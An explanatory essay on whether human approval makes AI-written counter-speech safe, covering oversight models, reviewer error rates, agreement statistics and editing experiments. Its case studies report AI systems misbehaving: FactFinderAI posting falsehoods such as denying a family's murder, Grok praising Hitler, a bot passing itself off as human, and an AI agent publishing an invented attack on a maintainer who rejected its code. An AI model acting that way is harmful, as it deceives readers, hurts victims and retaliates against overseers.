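# Human approval of AI-written counter-speech: whether it makes replies safe, and how well reviewers judge values

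## What counter-speech is and what a human approver is asked to judge

Counter-speech is a public reply that disputes, corrects or discourages a hateful or false post. It is an alternative to removing the post, which stays up with the reply beside it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write such replies in bulk, and many researchers and policymakers want people to keep control of what appears. According to *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), which presents one such system, any real deployment requires human oversight and other safeguards. The strictest form of oversight is human approval, which means that no AI-written reply is posted until a person or group has accepted it. How much safer this makes the replies depends on what the approver can see and judge.

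Researchers define counter-speech differently. In *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, a review of 100 papers, Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) describe it as content that rebuts hate speech without aggression. In *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate*, Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024) found definitions that also require explicit condemnation of the hate or support for the people attacked. Most of this literature leaves replies to false posts to fact-checkers, though the two jobs overlap when a post is both hateful and misleading. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) studied such posts in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*.

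The 2023 preprint of the Chung review gives an invented post, "Immigrants are invading and stealing our resources", and a sample reply for each of eight counter-speech strategies. One reply cites studies finding that migrants on the whole pay more into public finances than they take out. Another warns that spreading hate is illegal and that the police will come to the poster's door. A third begins "As a British national", sympathises about how hard life is, and tells the poster that immigrants did not cause their unemployment. A fourth cheerfully praises what immigrants bring to British society and doubts that the health service could function without them.

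Charities write a lot of counter-speech, and some publish guidelines for it. Facebook has run campaigns to promote it. Volunteers also organise to write it, and Buerger (2024), in *Counterspeech*, describes #jagärhär, a Swedish group whose members answer hateful comments together and whose model has spread to more than a dozen other countries. Governments also take part. France's foreign ministry runs an account on X called French Response, which answers false claims with sarcasm and memes. It had more than 180,000 followers within months of its launch, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *France's 'French Response' uses memes and sarcasm to fight disinformation on X*.

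### From post to published reply

An automated system first has to find a post, and either software can scan for keywords or a person can choose the targets. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert who helped stop the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, combined the two in a bot described in Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026). He read the posting history of people who left abuse under his posts and put apparent serial harassers on a watchlist. The bot then intercepted and answered their later comments. It is a borderline case of counter-speech because its aim was to waste the trolls' time.

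A language model then drafts the reply from the post, a set of instructions and often some reference material. Schmidt and Koch (2026) built a browser tool for this in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*. The user pastes in a hateful comment, must add some of their own ideas, and picks a role (target, member of the targeted group, or ally), a style and a length. The tool finds the five most similar posts in a collection of about 5,000 hateful posts with replies, adds those posts and their replies to the model's instructions, and shows the user three suggestions to edit.

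A second program can then filter the drafts, for example by having another model grade them. Such grading is not yet reliable. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 freely downloadable models with human experts on relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and "suitableness", meaning whether a reply could go out unedited. Suitableness is the closest of the four to an approver's decision, and no model beat chance on it when scoring single replies. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

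A reviewer then accepts, edits or rejects the draft. That decision depends a lot on what the reviewer can see. Martone and colleagues gave their experts the post, the draft and the documents behind the draft, and had them mark the passages that supported the reply. The charities that Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) consulted for *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* wanted to know how old the post is, how many people have seen it, how many followers the poster has, and how well the poster seems to know the victim, none of which appears in the post or the draft. A reply to an old post can bring it new attention, so the right decision is sometimes to publish nothing.

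Finally, an account publishes the reply, with or without a label saying that AI wrote it. If the poster responds, the process repeats, and where human approval is required, a reviewer must decide whether to approve the next reply too.

### Approval, monitoring and periodic checks

"Human oversight" covers much more than approval. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes it as the active involvement of at least one human operator in monitoring, so an organisation could meet that description without anyone reading a reply before it is posted.

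The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI name three approaches to human oversight, which apply roughly as follows to counter-speech. With a human in the loop, a person approves every reply. With a human on the loop, the system posts by itself while someone watches and can step in. Hutchins's bot worked this way. He chose the targets and the replies went out automatically, but in one exchange he stopped the bot and told the troll that the replies came from a bot. With a human in command, a person has authority over the whole system, checks its overall performance from time to time, and decides whether to keep using it.

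Approval can stop an insult before it is posted, whereas a monitor may catch it only after the victim has read it. Periodic checks happen even later, but they can expose patterns across thousands of replies that someone reading one draft at a time would miss. An organisation can combine all three. EDPS (2026) recommends in its checklist on human intervention that the formality of oversight match the risk, and warns that how well oversight works depends heavily on how it is designed and practised.

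### Five questions inside "safe"

A reviewer who calls a reply safe could mean that it is civil, that it is true, that it is honest about who is speaking, that its stance on the disputed question fits the publisher's mandate, or that it does good once posted.

Civility is the easiest to judge from the text alone, though some cases are borderline. The reply about the police contains no insult but comes close to a threat, and Bonaldi and colleagues pass on the advice that warnings should never become threats.

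An approver usually has to look something up to judge whether a reply is true. The claim about migrants and public finances may be true for one country and decade but false for another. The police warning is false wherever the post is legal.

A reply can make a true argument and still be dishonest about who is speaking. "As a British national" is true when a British volunteer types it, but when a model generates it for an organisation's account, there is no such person, and a British reviewer's approval does not obviously fix that. Hutchins told his model that it was "a calm, confident human being", and one user reportedly spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with it before learning that it wasn't human. In a focus group run by Dinkar and colleagues, members of a charity's young people's activist group agreed unanimously that AI-generated counter-speech should be identified as such.

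Which stance fits depends on who is publishing the reply. Martone and colleagues used two rulebooks. The European fact-checkers' code asks for precise, non-partisan, unemotional language, while the charities' guidelines ask writers to empathise with the fears behind a hateful post and to challenge its stereotypes. The cheerful reply about immigrants suits a charity but not a fact-checker. In one real example, the post claimed that even Barack Obama had called unchecked immigration unfair. The model's draft put his remarks in context, then added a sentence about recognising immigrants' contributions to society. The fact-checker supplied the missing date, 2005, and deleted the extra sentence, which wasn't rude but broke the code. A charity's editor might well have kept it.

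A reply can also take a stance that no mandate would excuse. Bonaldi and colleagues reproduce a reply to a post that called for the murder of Jews. The reply proposes alternatives to "removing" them, such as converting them to another religion. It is calm and coherent, but it accepts the premise that Jews should disappear.

To answer the last question, the reviewer has to predict what effect a reply will have. Buerger reports that most counterspeakers hope to influence onlookers, since changing the hater's mind is very difficult, so a reply can succeed even if it doesn't persuade the poster. There is little evidence on whether replies change behaviour. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Donnay and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment on Twitter in which empathetic replies had small effects, and humour and warnings had no consistent effects. The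 choice of reply also depends on who is being answered. Some charities told Dinkar and colleagues that they would use sarcasm or shaming on an abuser with a large following and a kinder tone with a young person at risk of radicalisation, even if both had posted the same words.

Research scales for grading replies cover only part of this. Alali and colleagues used the four qualities listed above, and Schmidt and Koch had people rate empathy, non-toxicity, relevance, specificity and persuasiveness. Neither scale has a separate score for accuracy or disclosure, so a reply could score well on both scales and still mislead.

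### Whose values, and at what level

Value alignment is how well a reply, or a system's whole output, promotes the values it is supposed to serve. Every reply can be aligned while the whole output is not. Suppose supporters of two parties post false claims equally often, and a system answers 900 from one side and 100 from the other. Every reply is civil, accurate and within the mandate, so the reviewer rightly approves all 1,000. The output still has a slant, a lean toward one political side, because of which posts the software chose to answer, and a reviewer who sees only the drafts cannot see this.

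Schmidt and Koch's study of ten participants offers a milder case. The designers had built empathy into the tool's default guidelines and ranked those guidelines above whatever the user typed. Any single empathetic suggestion would pass review. Over many suggestions, however, participants noticed that asking for wit, judgement or hard facts often had no effect, and some people from the targeted groups found the formulaic sympathy for the hater inauthentic or even invalidating.

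Calling a reply "aligned" requires saying whose values it is aligned with. The publisher's mandate is the obvious standard for an approver, but the people under attack and the audience may want something else. French Response, for example, serves the French state and uses sarcasm as a matter of policy. Ruslan Trad, a security expert quoted by Nilsson-Julien, objects that diplomats who adopt trolling tactics legitimize provocation as a style of debate. A reviewer at the ministry could apply the house style perfectly without addressing that objection. Targeted groups have also had little say in the research. Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 publications on counter-speech and found that human input came largely from computer scientists. In 26 of the publications, the authors or other academics did the annotating or evaluating.

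### What a filter can and cannot remove

Two numbers describe a reviewer's performance. The detection rate is the share of unacceptable replies that the reviewer stops, and the false-rejection rate is the share of acceptable replies that the reviewer also stops. In a hypothetical example, 2% of 10,000 drafts are unacceptable, and reviewers have a detection rate of 80% and a false-rejection rate of 10%.

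| | Drafts | Rejected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 9,800 | 980 | 8,820 |
| Unacceptable | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,140 | 8,860 |

Bad replies fall from 2% of the drafts to 40 in 8,860, or about 0.45% of what appears. In general, if *p* is the share of bad drafts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, the bad share of published replies is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

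If *d* equals *f*, the reviewers reject good and bad drafts at the same rate, so the share of bad drafts among those approved stays at 2% however many they reject. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-rejection rate.

Review lowers the rate of bad replies, but their number can still rise. If easier drafting raises the volume tenfold, the same reviewers let through 400 bad replies, twice as many as the original 10,000 drafts contained before any review. The overall catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors get through. If half of the 200 bad drafts are abusive and half are false, and reviewers catch 95 of the abusive ones and 65 of the false ones, they still catch 80% overall, but 35 of the 40 they miss are false.

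The 2% depends on a judgement about how strict the standard should be, and a demanding standard could make it far higher. In the data that Alali and colleagues used, experts gave the lowest mark for suitableness to 693 of 1,386 replies, all written by people.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Detection rates presuppose that someone knows which replies are unacceptable. Often the only available standard is other people's opinion, so researchers measure how far judges agree. Raw agreement flatters them. If nearly every draft is fine, two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

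κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Zero is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of replies and agree on 90% of them. By chance, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The score is modest because the reviewers often disagree about which replies to reject. Out of 100 replies, both approve 85, both reject 5, and they split on the other 10, so each reviewer approves half of the ten replies the other rejects.

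A reviewer who approves everything gets a kappa of 0 against any colleague who sometimes rejects, however high their raw agreement. Alali and colleagues saw the same effect in four of their models, which gave every reply the lowest score in 47 of 48 test set-ups and so had a kappa of 0. They use a common scale that calls kappa values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

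Judges can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may miss the same things. When the same team had models pick the more coherent of two replies to one post, agreement between two of the models was 0.76, but neither model's agreement with the experts exceeded about 0.21.

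## FactFinderAI and the case for requiring approval

In late January 2025 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that an X account called FactFinderAI, which normally defended Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza, had been attacking pro-Israel accounts and posting falsehoods. The case is a natural starting point for the argument about human approval because the account posted such replies for months, and nobody has reported that a person read them first.

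### What the account posted

FactFinderAI called itself a "neutral voice" that countered "misinformation" with "AI-driven facts". FakeReporter, an Israeli group that monitors disinformation, found that it posted only AI-generated content about the war and took a pro-Israel line. The New Arab's *Israeli 'propaganda' AI bot turns itself into 'pro-Palestine machine'* (2025) reports that it had about 3,600 followers and had posted 151,000 replies to other people but only 15 posts of its own. Arab News' *Israeli-designed AI bot publishes pro-Palestinian messages* (2025) reports that its development began at the start of the war in October 2023. If it began posting then, it averaged a little over 300 replies a day.

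Most replies kept to the pro-Israel line, but some contradicted it. When someone praised the ethnic diversity of the Israeli army, the bot called Israeli soldiers "white colonizers in apartheid Israel". It sent readers to a pro-Palestinian news account and a Gaza charity. It answered a video about European countries recognising Palestine by urging Germany to do the same (Al-Sibai, 2025, *Calls IDF Soldiers "Colonizers" and Demands Palestinian Statehood*). It also agreed with a user who had called Antony Blinken, Joe Biden's secretary of state, the "butcher of Gaza". On UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, it argued both sides. Some replies amplified calls to defund the agency, while others praised its "crucial role" (Middle East Eye, *'White colonizers'*). One reply rejected the two-state solution in favour of "a three- or four-state solution".

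Other replies were false. The bot denied that an Israeli family had died in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and it blamed Israel for a proposed US ban on TikTok. When Oli London, a pro-Israel influencer, posted pictures of three women shortly before Hamas released them, the bot replied that "the hostages mentioned in the post are not accurate".

The Blinken and Germany replies agreed with posts that the account should have opposed, while the army and hostage replies contradicted posts that it should have supported. A bot with instructions to answer posts about Israel, but no reliable way to identify which side a post took, would make both mistakes. The hostage reply may also have a more ordinary cause, since a model trained months earlier would have had no information about whom Hamas was freeing that week. These are guesses, because the operators have not published the model or its instructions.

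### Who ran it, and whether anyone checked

Haaretz could not establish whether the Israeli government funded the account or activists built it independently. FakeReporter found ties between the account and Jewish Onliner, another pro-Israel project that relies on AI, and connected both to activists, including an Israeli woman who works at Act.il. Act.il is an organisation based at Reichman University that campaigns against boycotts of Israel. One of its early goals was to create a platform for tracking and answering anti-Israel content.

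There was some basis for suspecting the government. L'Orient Today's *When a pro-Israeli bot turns against its own* cites ministry documents showing at least 2 million shekels (about $550,000) for AI advocacy projects since the war began, including one called Hasbara Commando that generated comments automatically. (Hasbara, roughly "explaining", is the Hebrew term for Israel's public advocacy.) The New York Times reported in 2024 that the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for hundreds of fake accounts posing as Americans. NPR (2024) reported that the minister, Amichai Chikli, denied that campaign and accused FakeReporter of slander. None of this ties the ministry to FactFinderAI. A member of the Jewish Onliner team denied any government connection in an anonymous interview for the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Digital breadcrumbs lead to the team behind Jewish Onliner*, but the interview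 did not cover FactFinderAI.

Even less is known about how anyone checked the replies. Dawn blames "poor oversight", and Omer Benjakob, who wrote the Haaretz report, warned that such tactics can backfire without "strong editorial guardrails", but neither describes what oversight existed. A person could have approved every reply, since 300 a day at a minute each would take about five hours. But the bot probably posted automatically and its owners seldom checked the replies, because posts against the account's own side continued for at least eight months, from the Germany reply in May 2024 to the Blinken reply in January 2025.

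Journalists quoted about a dozen bad replies out of 151,000, and nobody has sampled the rest, so the error rate is unknown. The case shows what can happen without an effective check, but not how many of the errors an approver would have stopped.

### Words of Iron, Hutchins and Grok

Words of Iron was a website that helped volunteers post pro-Israel replies, with a person making the final decision each time. Israel Tech Guard, a volunteer group of developers, launched it days after the October 2023 attack, and its founder described it as a joint initiative with several government offices. A user picked a post from a list and received a ready-made reply, according to *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages*, a 2024 report by DFRLab, a research group that investigates influence campaigns. On X, the user then only had to press the publish button. The site awarded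 points for each click and a "Hasbara hero" badge for reaching the daily target.

DFRLab tracked the tool through a hashtag that the tool added to replies. Over five months, the hashtag appeared more than 40,000 times, from more than 5,000 accounts. One account posted over 300 copied replies on 13 October 2023, over 400 the next day and over 500 the day after. That last total is roughly one reply every two minutes through a 16-hour day. In two weeks, more than 600 accounts posted the same sentence about unity a total of over 1,400 times. Probably few of these people were weighing each reply.

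DFRLab describes no replies that contradicted the tool's own side, which is weak evidence in favour of human selection. The repeated wording suggests that the site drew on a preset list. If so, whoever wrote the list had already chosen the stance, and it isn't clear that a language model wrote any of it. Most replies also went to friendly posts, which are harder to misread. In January 2024 the site added an "Auto Pilot" option that automated even more of the process.

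Marcus Hutchins vetted his bot's targets but not its replies. Tech Times UK reports that he tested it for three days, instructing it to be "as annoying as possible" while keeping the troll engaged. He reasoned that trolls who get no answer move on to people whom the abuse hurts more. Checking targets protects innocent people whom the bot mistakes for harassers, but it does not control what the bot writes. Because the bot had one owner, a handful of targets and a short test, Hutchins could also monitor the exchanges himself, an advantage FactFinderAI's operators did not have.

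Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how one change to a chatbot's instructions can alter many public replies. Grok answers on X when users tag it, and nobody approves each answer. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. The company promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. In July, after an update with instructions not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later said the update had been live for 16 hours.

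A third change that week was deliberate. One of Grok's answers had listed misinformation as a leading threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day's version listed low birth rates instead. An approver at xAI would surely have stopped the praise of Hitler, but would probably have let the answer about birth rates through because it was what the owner wanted.

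### Models misread context

The first argument for requiring approval is that language models misunderstand the posts they answer. Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022) opposed fully automatic pipelines for this reason in *COUNTERGEDI*, which presents a system that steers a model's replies towards politeness or a chosen emotion. They concluded that language generation was still very far from producing coherent and meaningful replies, so people who do counter-speech had to take an active part. Their own examples support this. When asked for a joyful answer to a post containing a slur against disabled people, the system produced "we hope you have fun! mwahaha peace out and cool weather".

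This system ran on a model with 345 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Current models don't write like that, so incoherence is no longer a good reason to require approval. They can still make the kind of error FactFinderAI made with the hostages, where the reply is fluent but gets facts outside the post wrong. Better models with access to live news will make fewer of these errors, and a tired reviewer may misread a post that a model would get right. The premise still holds for fast-moving events, but fluency also weakens the case for approval, because a well-written mistake is harder for the reviewer to notice.

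### A wrong reply hurts the people it should defend

Chung and colleagues recommend that AI tools only suggest counter-speech, much as email tools suggest a sentence. They warn that models can produce toxic text unprompted, which may harm victims and bystanders and provoke the abuser into writing more. They also warn that if the software that finds hateful posts makes a mistake, the system publicly shames an innocent person. They cite evidence that these mistakes are uneven, since a widely used toxicity detector was more likely to flag African American English and less likely to flag anti-Black language.

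FactFinderAI illustrates the harm to victims. Relatives of a murdered family could have opened X and found an account supposedly on their side denying the murders.

Chung and colleagues also give the best argument against requiring approval. They compare counter-speech to the help covered by Good Samaritan laws, which protect people who make mistakes while helping someone in danger. On that view, well-meant counter-speech by a person or a machine is better than nothing, and waiting for approval leaves the victim without help. The analogy is strong when someone is receiving a lot of abuse at once. It fits an account that posts 300 replies a day for a year much less well, since its owner has plenty of time to arrange a check. Well-meant counter-speech is also not always better than nothing. Their review includes a study in which replies by individuals, as opposed to organised groups, could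 lead to more hate speech.

### AI text persuades, so errors matter

A false reply does more damage if people believe it. Chung and colleagues note that language models often produce convincing but untrue statements, and a label such as "AI-driven facts" encourages readers to trust a reply more.

But how persuasive a message is depends on its setting. A chatbot that holds someone in a long conversation may well change their mind, but a single sentence under someone else's post, from an account with fewer than 4,000 followers, probably changes few. Words of Iron had far more people behind it, and DFRLab still judged its impact limited, with activity peaking on 13 October 2023 and then falling quickly. If this is a reason to play down the harm of false replies, it is also a reason to play down the benefit of true ones, because there is little reason to automate a reply that can't persuade onlookers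 a rumour is false.

The need for approval doesn't depend on persuasion anyway. The denial of the family's murder was cruel whether or not anyone believed it.

### Someone must answer for what is said

When a person writes an insult or a lie, others can demand a correction, but they have nobody to ask if the writer is an anonymous bot. Scott Shambaugh describes a case outside counter-speech in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library, and he rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him that presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh did not know who owned the agent.

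The cases in this section suggest that knowing who publishes a reply matters more for accountability than having a person approve it. Nobody approved Grok's replies in July 2025, but it was clear which company was responsible, and xAI apologised. People approved each Words of Iron reply, but it is hard to say who should answer for a sentence that 600 accounts posted. Some of those accounts belonged to identifiable people, including Israel's deputy consul in Miami, whose replies matched the tool's wording. At least 200 other accounts that amplified the tool's messages were created after the attack, and many of these had no picture and an automatically assigned name. If FactFinderAI had had an approver, that person would presumably have been as anonymous as its owners.

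The matplotlib maintainers already required more than approval. Anyone submitting new code must involve a person who can show that they understand the change. Under a similar rule for counter-speech, the approver would have to explain why a reply is true and why it fits the post. Few of the people clicking through replies on Words of Iron could have done that 500 times in a day.

### A reviewer can stop the error in time

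The argument depends mostly on this premise, because the others only show that errors are bad. Approval does have an advantage in timing. xAI's faulty update ran for 16 hours before the company dealt with it, and an approver would have seen the first bad reply before anyone else.

How well human approval would work depends on the error. Any pro-Israel reviewer would have stopped "white colonizers" at a glance. The hostage reply looked like a routine correction, so a reviewer would have had to check the news to catch the error. Experiments described later show that people sometimes accept a machine's output when they should question it.

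An automatic filter might catch the same errors faster and more cheaply. Much of what embarrassed FactFinderAI's owners was the stance its replies took, and a second model could check whether each draft argued against Israel. In the COUNTERGEDI study, Saha and colleagues trained classifiers for politeness, toxicity and four emotions, and scored them with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The toxicity classifier scored only 0.60, while all the others scored at least 0.93. The study used small models in 2022, and newer filters should do better. But even a perfect toxicity filter would have passed the Germany reply and the hostage reply, because both were polite. A filter for facts needs information that the drafting model lacked, or it will repeat the model's mistakes.

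The case for requiring approval therefore depends on how much it adds once a filter is in place. In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts, 200 of them bad, suppose a filter stops 160 of the bad ones before review. A reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining 40 leaves 8. But the filter missed those 40, so they are likely to be harder than average to catch. If the reviewer catches only half of them, approval stops 20 bad replies, and someone has to read thousands of good ones to find them. That work would be justified if the 20 replies denied a murder, but might not be if they were only clumsily worded.

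Operators also turn to automation because they are short of people. *Battling Anti-Israel Hate with AI Bots*, a promotional article from the Technion, calls Israel's public advocacy "chronically understaffed" and praises tools that would instantly generate the best counterargument to a post. A short-staffed team will be tempted to approve replies quickly or post them without approval, as the "Auto Pilot" option on Words of Iron suggests.

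### Approval enforces the operator's values

If FactFinderAI had employed a careful approver who shared its owners' aims, that person would have removed the calls to recognise Palestine and donate to Gaza, along with the phrase "white colonizers". The approver would probably have passed a reply from 31 December 2024, which denied that babies in Gaza were dying of cold for lack of Israeli help. Readers would have seen a more consistently one-sided account, still presented as neutral, without the contradictions that drew the attention of Haaretz and FakeReporter.

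This is the most serious objection to treating approval as a general safeguard. Better reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, because they would serve the operator more faithfully. Chung and colleagues raise a related worry, that methods for answering hate could also be used to silence other voices. Words of Iron went some way towards that, because it not only supplied replies but also listed posts for its users to report to the platforms, including posts by Palestinian journalists and by a group called Scottish Jews Against Zionism. The site's supporters and opponents both exercised human judgement, but they used the site for opposite ends. Guy Christensen, a pro-Palestinian influencer whose videos were on the list, asked his followers to report the posts that the site promoted and support the ones it targeted. Others rewrote its ready-made replies to back Palestine.

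A defender of approval can fairly reply that a newspaper's editor also enforces the newspaper's values, and few people think the paper would be better without one. But a newspaper's readers know whose paper it is, while FactFinderAI's readers did not know who was behind the account, and adding an approver would not have changed that. Chung and colleagues suggest giving the people targeted by hate speech a say in deciding what deserves a reply, which would bring in values other than the operator's. In a war where both sides see themselves as the target, someone would still have to decide whom to ask.

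## How experts edit and grade counter-speech

The Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy, has run several experiments in which people accept, edit or discard machine-written counter-speech. These experiments are the closest thing there is to a record of how many drafts careful reviewers discard, how much they rewrite and how long they take. The researchers mostly wanted good examples for training language models, so nobody posted the replies, and approving a bad one hurt no one. Someone approving replies for a live account might be more careful or more rushed.

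### Draft, filter, edit

In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) split the work into drafting, filtering and editing. They further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on replies by charity staff, then used it to produce 2,700 pairs of hateful posts and replies. A filter removed weak pairs. Five experts from the charity Stop Hate UK then reviewed the remaining replies, editing those that a small change would fix and accepting or discarding the rest.

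The team tried three filters and also showed the experts some unfiltered drafts. For two of the filters, two non-specialists scored each pair from 0 (unsuitable) to 3 (extremely good) and were told to trust their intuition. The lenient filter passed a pair if both scores were at least 1, and the strict filter required both to be at least 2. The third filter was a small classifier model trained partly on those scores.

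| Filter | Drafts passed on | Passed drafts that experts kept | Expert time per usable reply | Implied detection rate | Implied false-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45% | 76 seconds | – | – |
| Non-specialists, lenient | 33% | 54% | 72 seconds | 73% | 61% |
| Classifier | 40% | 63% | 68 seconds | 73% | 44% |
| Non-specialists, strict | 10% | 72% | 49 seconds | 95% | 84% |

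The last two columns follow from the others if we treat the experts' decisions as correct. Of 1,000 drafts, the experts would keep about 450, since they kept 45% of the unfiltered ones they judged. The strict filter would pass 100, of which the experts would keep 72. The filter therefore stops 522 of the 550 unusable drafts, but also 378 of the 450 usable ones. These figures are rough because the experts judged only 400 pairs, about 100 in each condition.

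The experts discarded 28% of the replies that passed even the strict filter, which required both non-specialists to call a reply suitable as it stood. The replies that passed were also duller. Many amounted to little more than "This is not true", because two people can easily agree on a reply that makes no specific claim. Similarly, when the researchers tuned the classifier to make very few false approvals, its approvals shifted towards stock lines like "Evidence please?", so they settled for a version that made more of them. An organisation that requires two approvals for every reply should expect the same drift towards unobjectionable but uninformative replies.

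With machine drafts, the experts needed between 49 and 76 seconds per reply, compared with about 480 seconds to write one from scratch. But the 480-second figure comes from different people, in a 2019 project by Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues. The comparison also leaves out the non-specialists, who spent about 703 seconds for every pair that passed the strict filter. Adding the experts' 49 seconds brings the total to more than 12 minutes of human time per reply, compared with eight minutes for writing one unaided. Unfiltered drafts and drafts filtered by the classifier don't require the non-specialists' time.

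The team measured the experts' edits with a score called HTER. It divides the number of words and phrases an editor inserts, deletes, replaces or moves by the length of the edited text. Five such changes in a 20-word reply give a score of 0.25. Above 0.4, editing is about as much work as rewriting. The average was between 0.1 and 0.2 in every condition. Tekiroğlu and colleagues concluded that the experts edited only what was easy to fix. This affects how to read the acceptance rates, because a reviewer who had to save every draft would edit far more.

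### Retraining the model on edited replies

A year later the institute adapted the process so that it could be repeated. In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (2021), Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on 880 pairs written by 20 experts from two charities. Reviewers worked through the model's output until they had about 500 acceptable pairs. The researchers then added those pairs to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. They ran this cycle four times in all.

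The reviewers were three interns who trained for two weeks. They read charity guidelines and all 880 starting pairs, studied 100 pairs that an expert had edited, and then practised editing and discussed the results with a charity worker. Unlike the experts in 2020, they were also told to check any fact or statistic in a reply.

| Loop | Accepted untouched | Accepted after editing | Discarded | HTER of accepted pairs | Repetition rate |
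|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 35.8% | 62.7% | 0.44 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 34.0% | 64.1% | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 47.1% | 47.3% | 0.35 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.1% | 39.0% | 0.27 | 8.0 |

At first the interns kept 37% of the pairs, compared with the 45% that the charity's experts had kept from a similar model. Some of their edits show what a trained reviewer can add. One draft answered the claim that Jews were behind the 9/11 attacks by saying that Muslims had committed them. The reviewer changed "Muslims" to "al Qaeda extremists". The original draft was polite and on topic, and a filter for abusive language would have passed it, but it defended one group by blaming another. A draft about transgender people included a garbled statistic that hate crimes were both rising and down. The reviewer replaced it with the claim that they had almost doubled since 2014.

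By the fourth loop, the interns were discarding far fewer pairs and editing the rest less, but the repetition rate, which measures how often the same word sequences recur, had more than doubled. The replies they left untouched were shorter than the others, and the interns described them as rather stereotyped, along the lines of "you cannot say this about an entire religion". Part of the apparent improvement came from the model learning which safe phrases the interns would accept.

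The interns might also have become more lenient over 18 weeks of reading hateful posts, but a later round of the experiment suggests that this wasn't the main cause. In that round, the researchers tried four ways of making the model's output more varied, such as training it on arguments from a debating website. The share of untouched pairs fell back to between 3% and 6%, and the share of edited pairs rose to between 53% and 66%. Lenient reviewers would probably have approved the new pairs without editing them too.

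The loop also skewed which groups the pairs covered, which reviewers could not have seen from any single decision. By the fourth loop, more than half of the accepted pairs concerned Muslims, while those about Jews, migrants and disabled people had dwindled. The researchers noticed the imbalance by counting targets across the whole collection, and largely corrected it by steering the model towards particular groups. In a live system, the imbalance would have meant defending some groups much more often than others.

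Fanton and colleagues recommended that AI systems only suggest replies and leave the final decision to a person, as did the review by Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues. The data from Fanton and colleagues support the weaker claim that GPT-2 needed an editor, since even at its best only about one in nine of its replies was usable without editing.

### Editing the work of a better model

Language models newer than GPT-2 still write vague counter-speech. In *Machines Against Rage*, a doctoral thesis from the same institute, Bonaldi (2025) identifies vagueness as one of their major weaknesses in this task. They tend to write replies that would technically answer any hateful post and so engage with none in particular. A reviewer who reads one draft at a time can easily miss this, because nothing a vague reply says is wrong.

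The institute's latest experiment used GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from 2024, and gave it documents to draw on. Martone and colleagues had 23 experts (11 fact-checkers and 12 charity workers) revise 324 of its drafts. The experts left 40% of the drafts unchanged. The figure for GPT-2 had been 11% at most, but the tasks differed enough that the comparison is only a rough guide to progress.

The experts took eight minutes per reply on average, or 44 hours in all. Writing a reply from scratch had also taken eight minutes in 2019. The drafts were much better than GPT-2's, so the work probably took longer than in 2020 because the experts had to check each claim against its source. In 2020 they only had to judge whether the reply suited the post. If so, much of the time saved in 2020 came from skipping verification, and an organisation that wants its approvers to vouch for the facts should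 allow several minutes per reply.

Charity workers edited a larger share of their drafts than fact-checkers did. They edited 73% of the drafts written to their own guidelines, while fact-checkers edited 45% of those written to theirs. On drafts written to a mixed set of guidelines that both groups worked with, charity workers edited 68% and fact-checkers 44%. Only one expert saw each draft, so the two groups can't be compared on the same drafts, but a draft's chance of being left unedited probably depended partly on who received it.

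How often reviewers saw a phrase may also have affected whether they cut it. GPT-4o mini often wrote "it's important to recognize". The charity workers often deleted the phrase, while the fact-checkers were more likely to leave it in. Martone and colleagues suggest that the fact-checkers were less sensitive to it because it appeared less often in the drafts written to their own code. A reviewer who sees only a few drafts can't be expected to catch a phrase that is a problem only when repeated.

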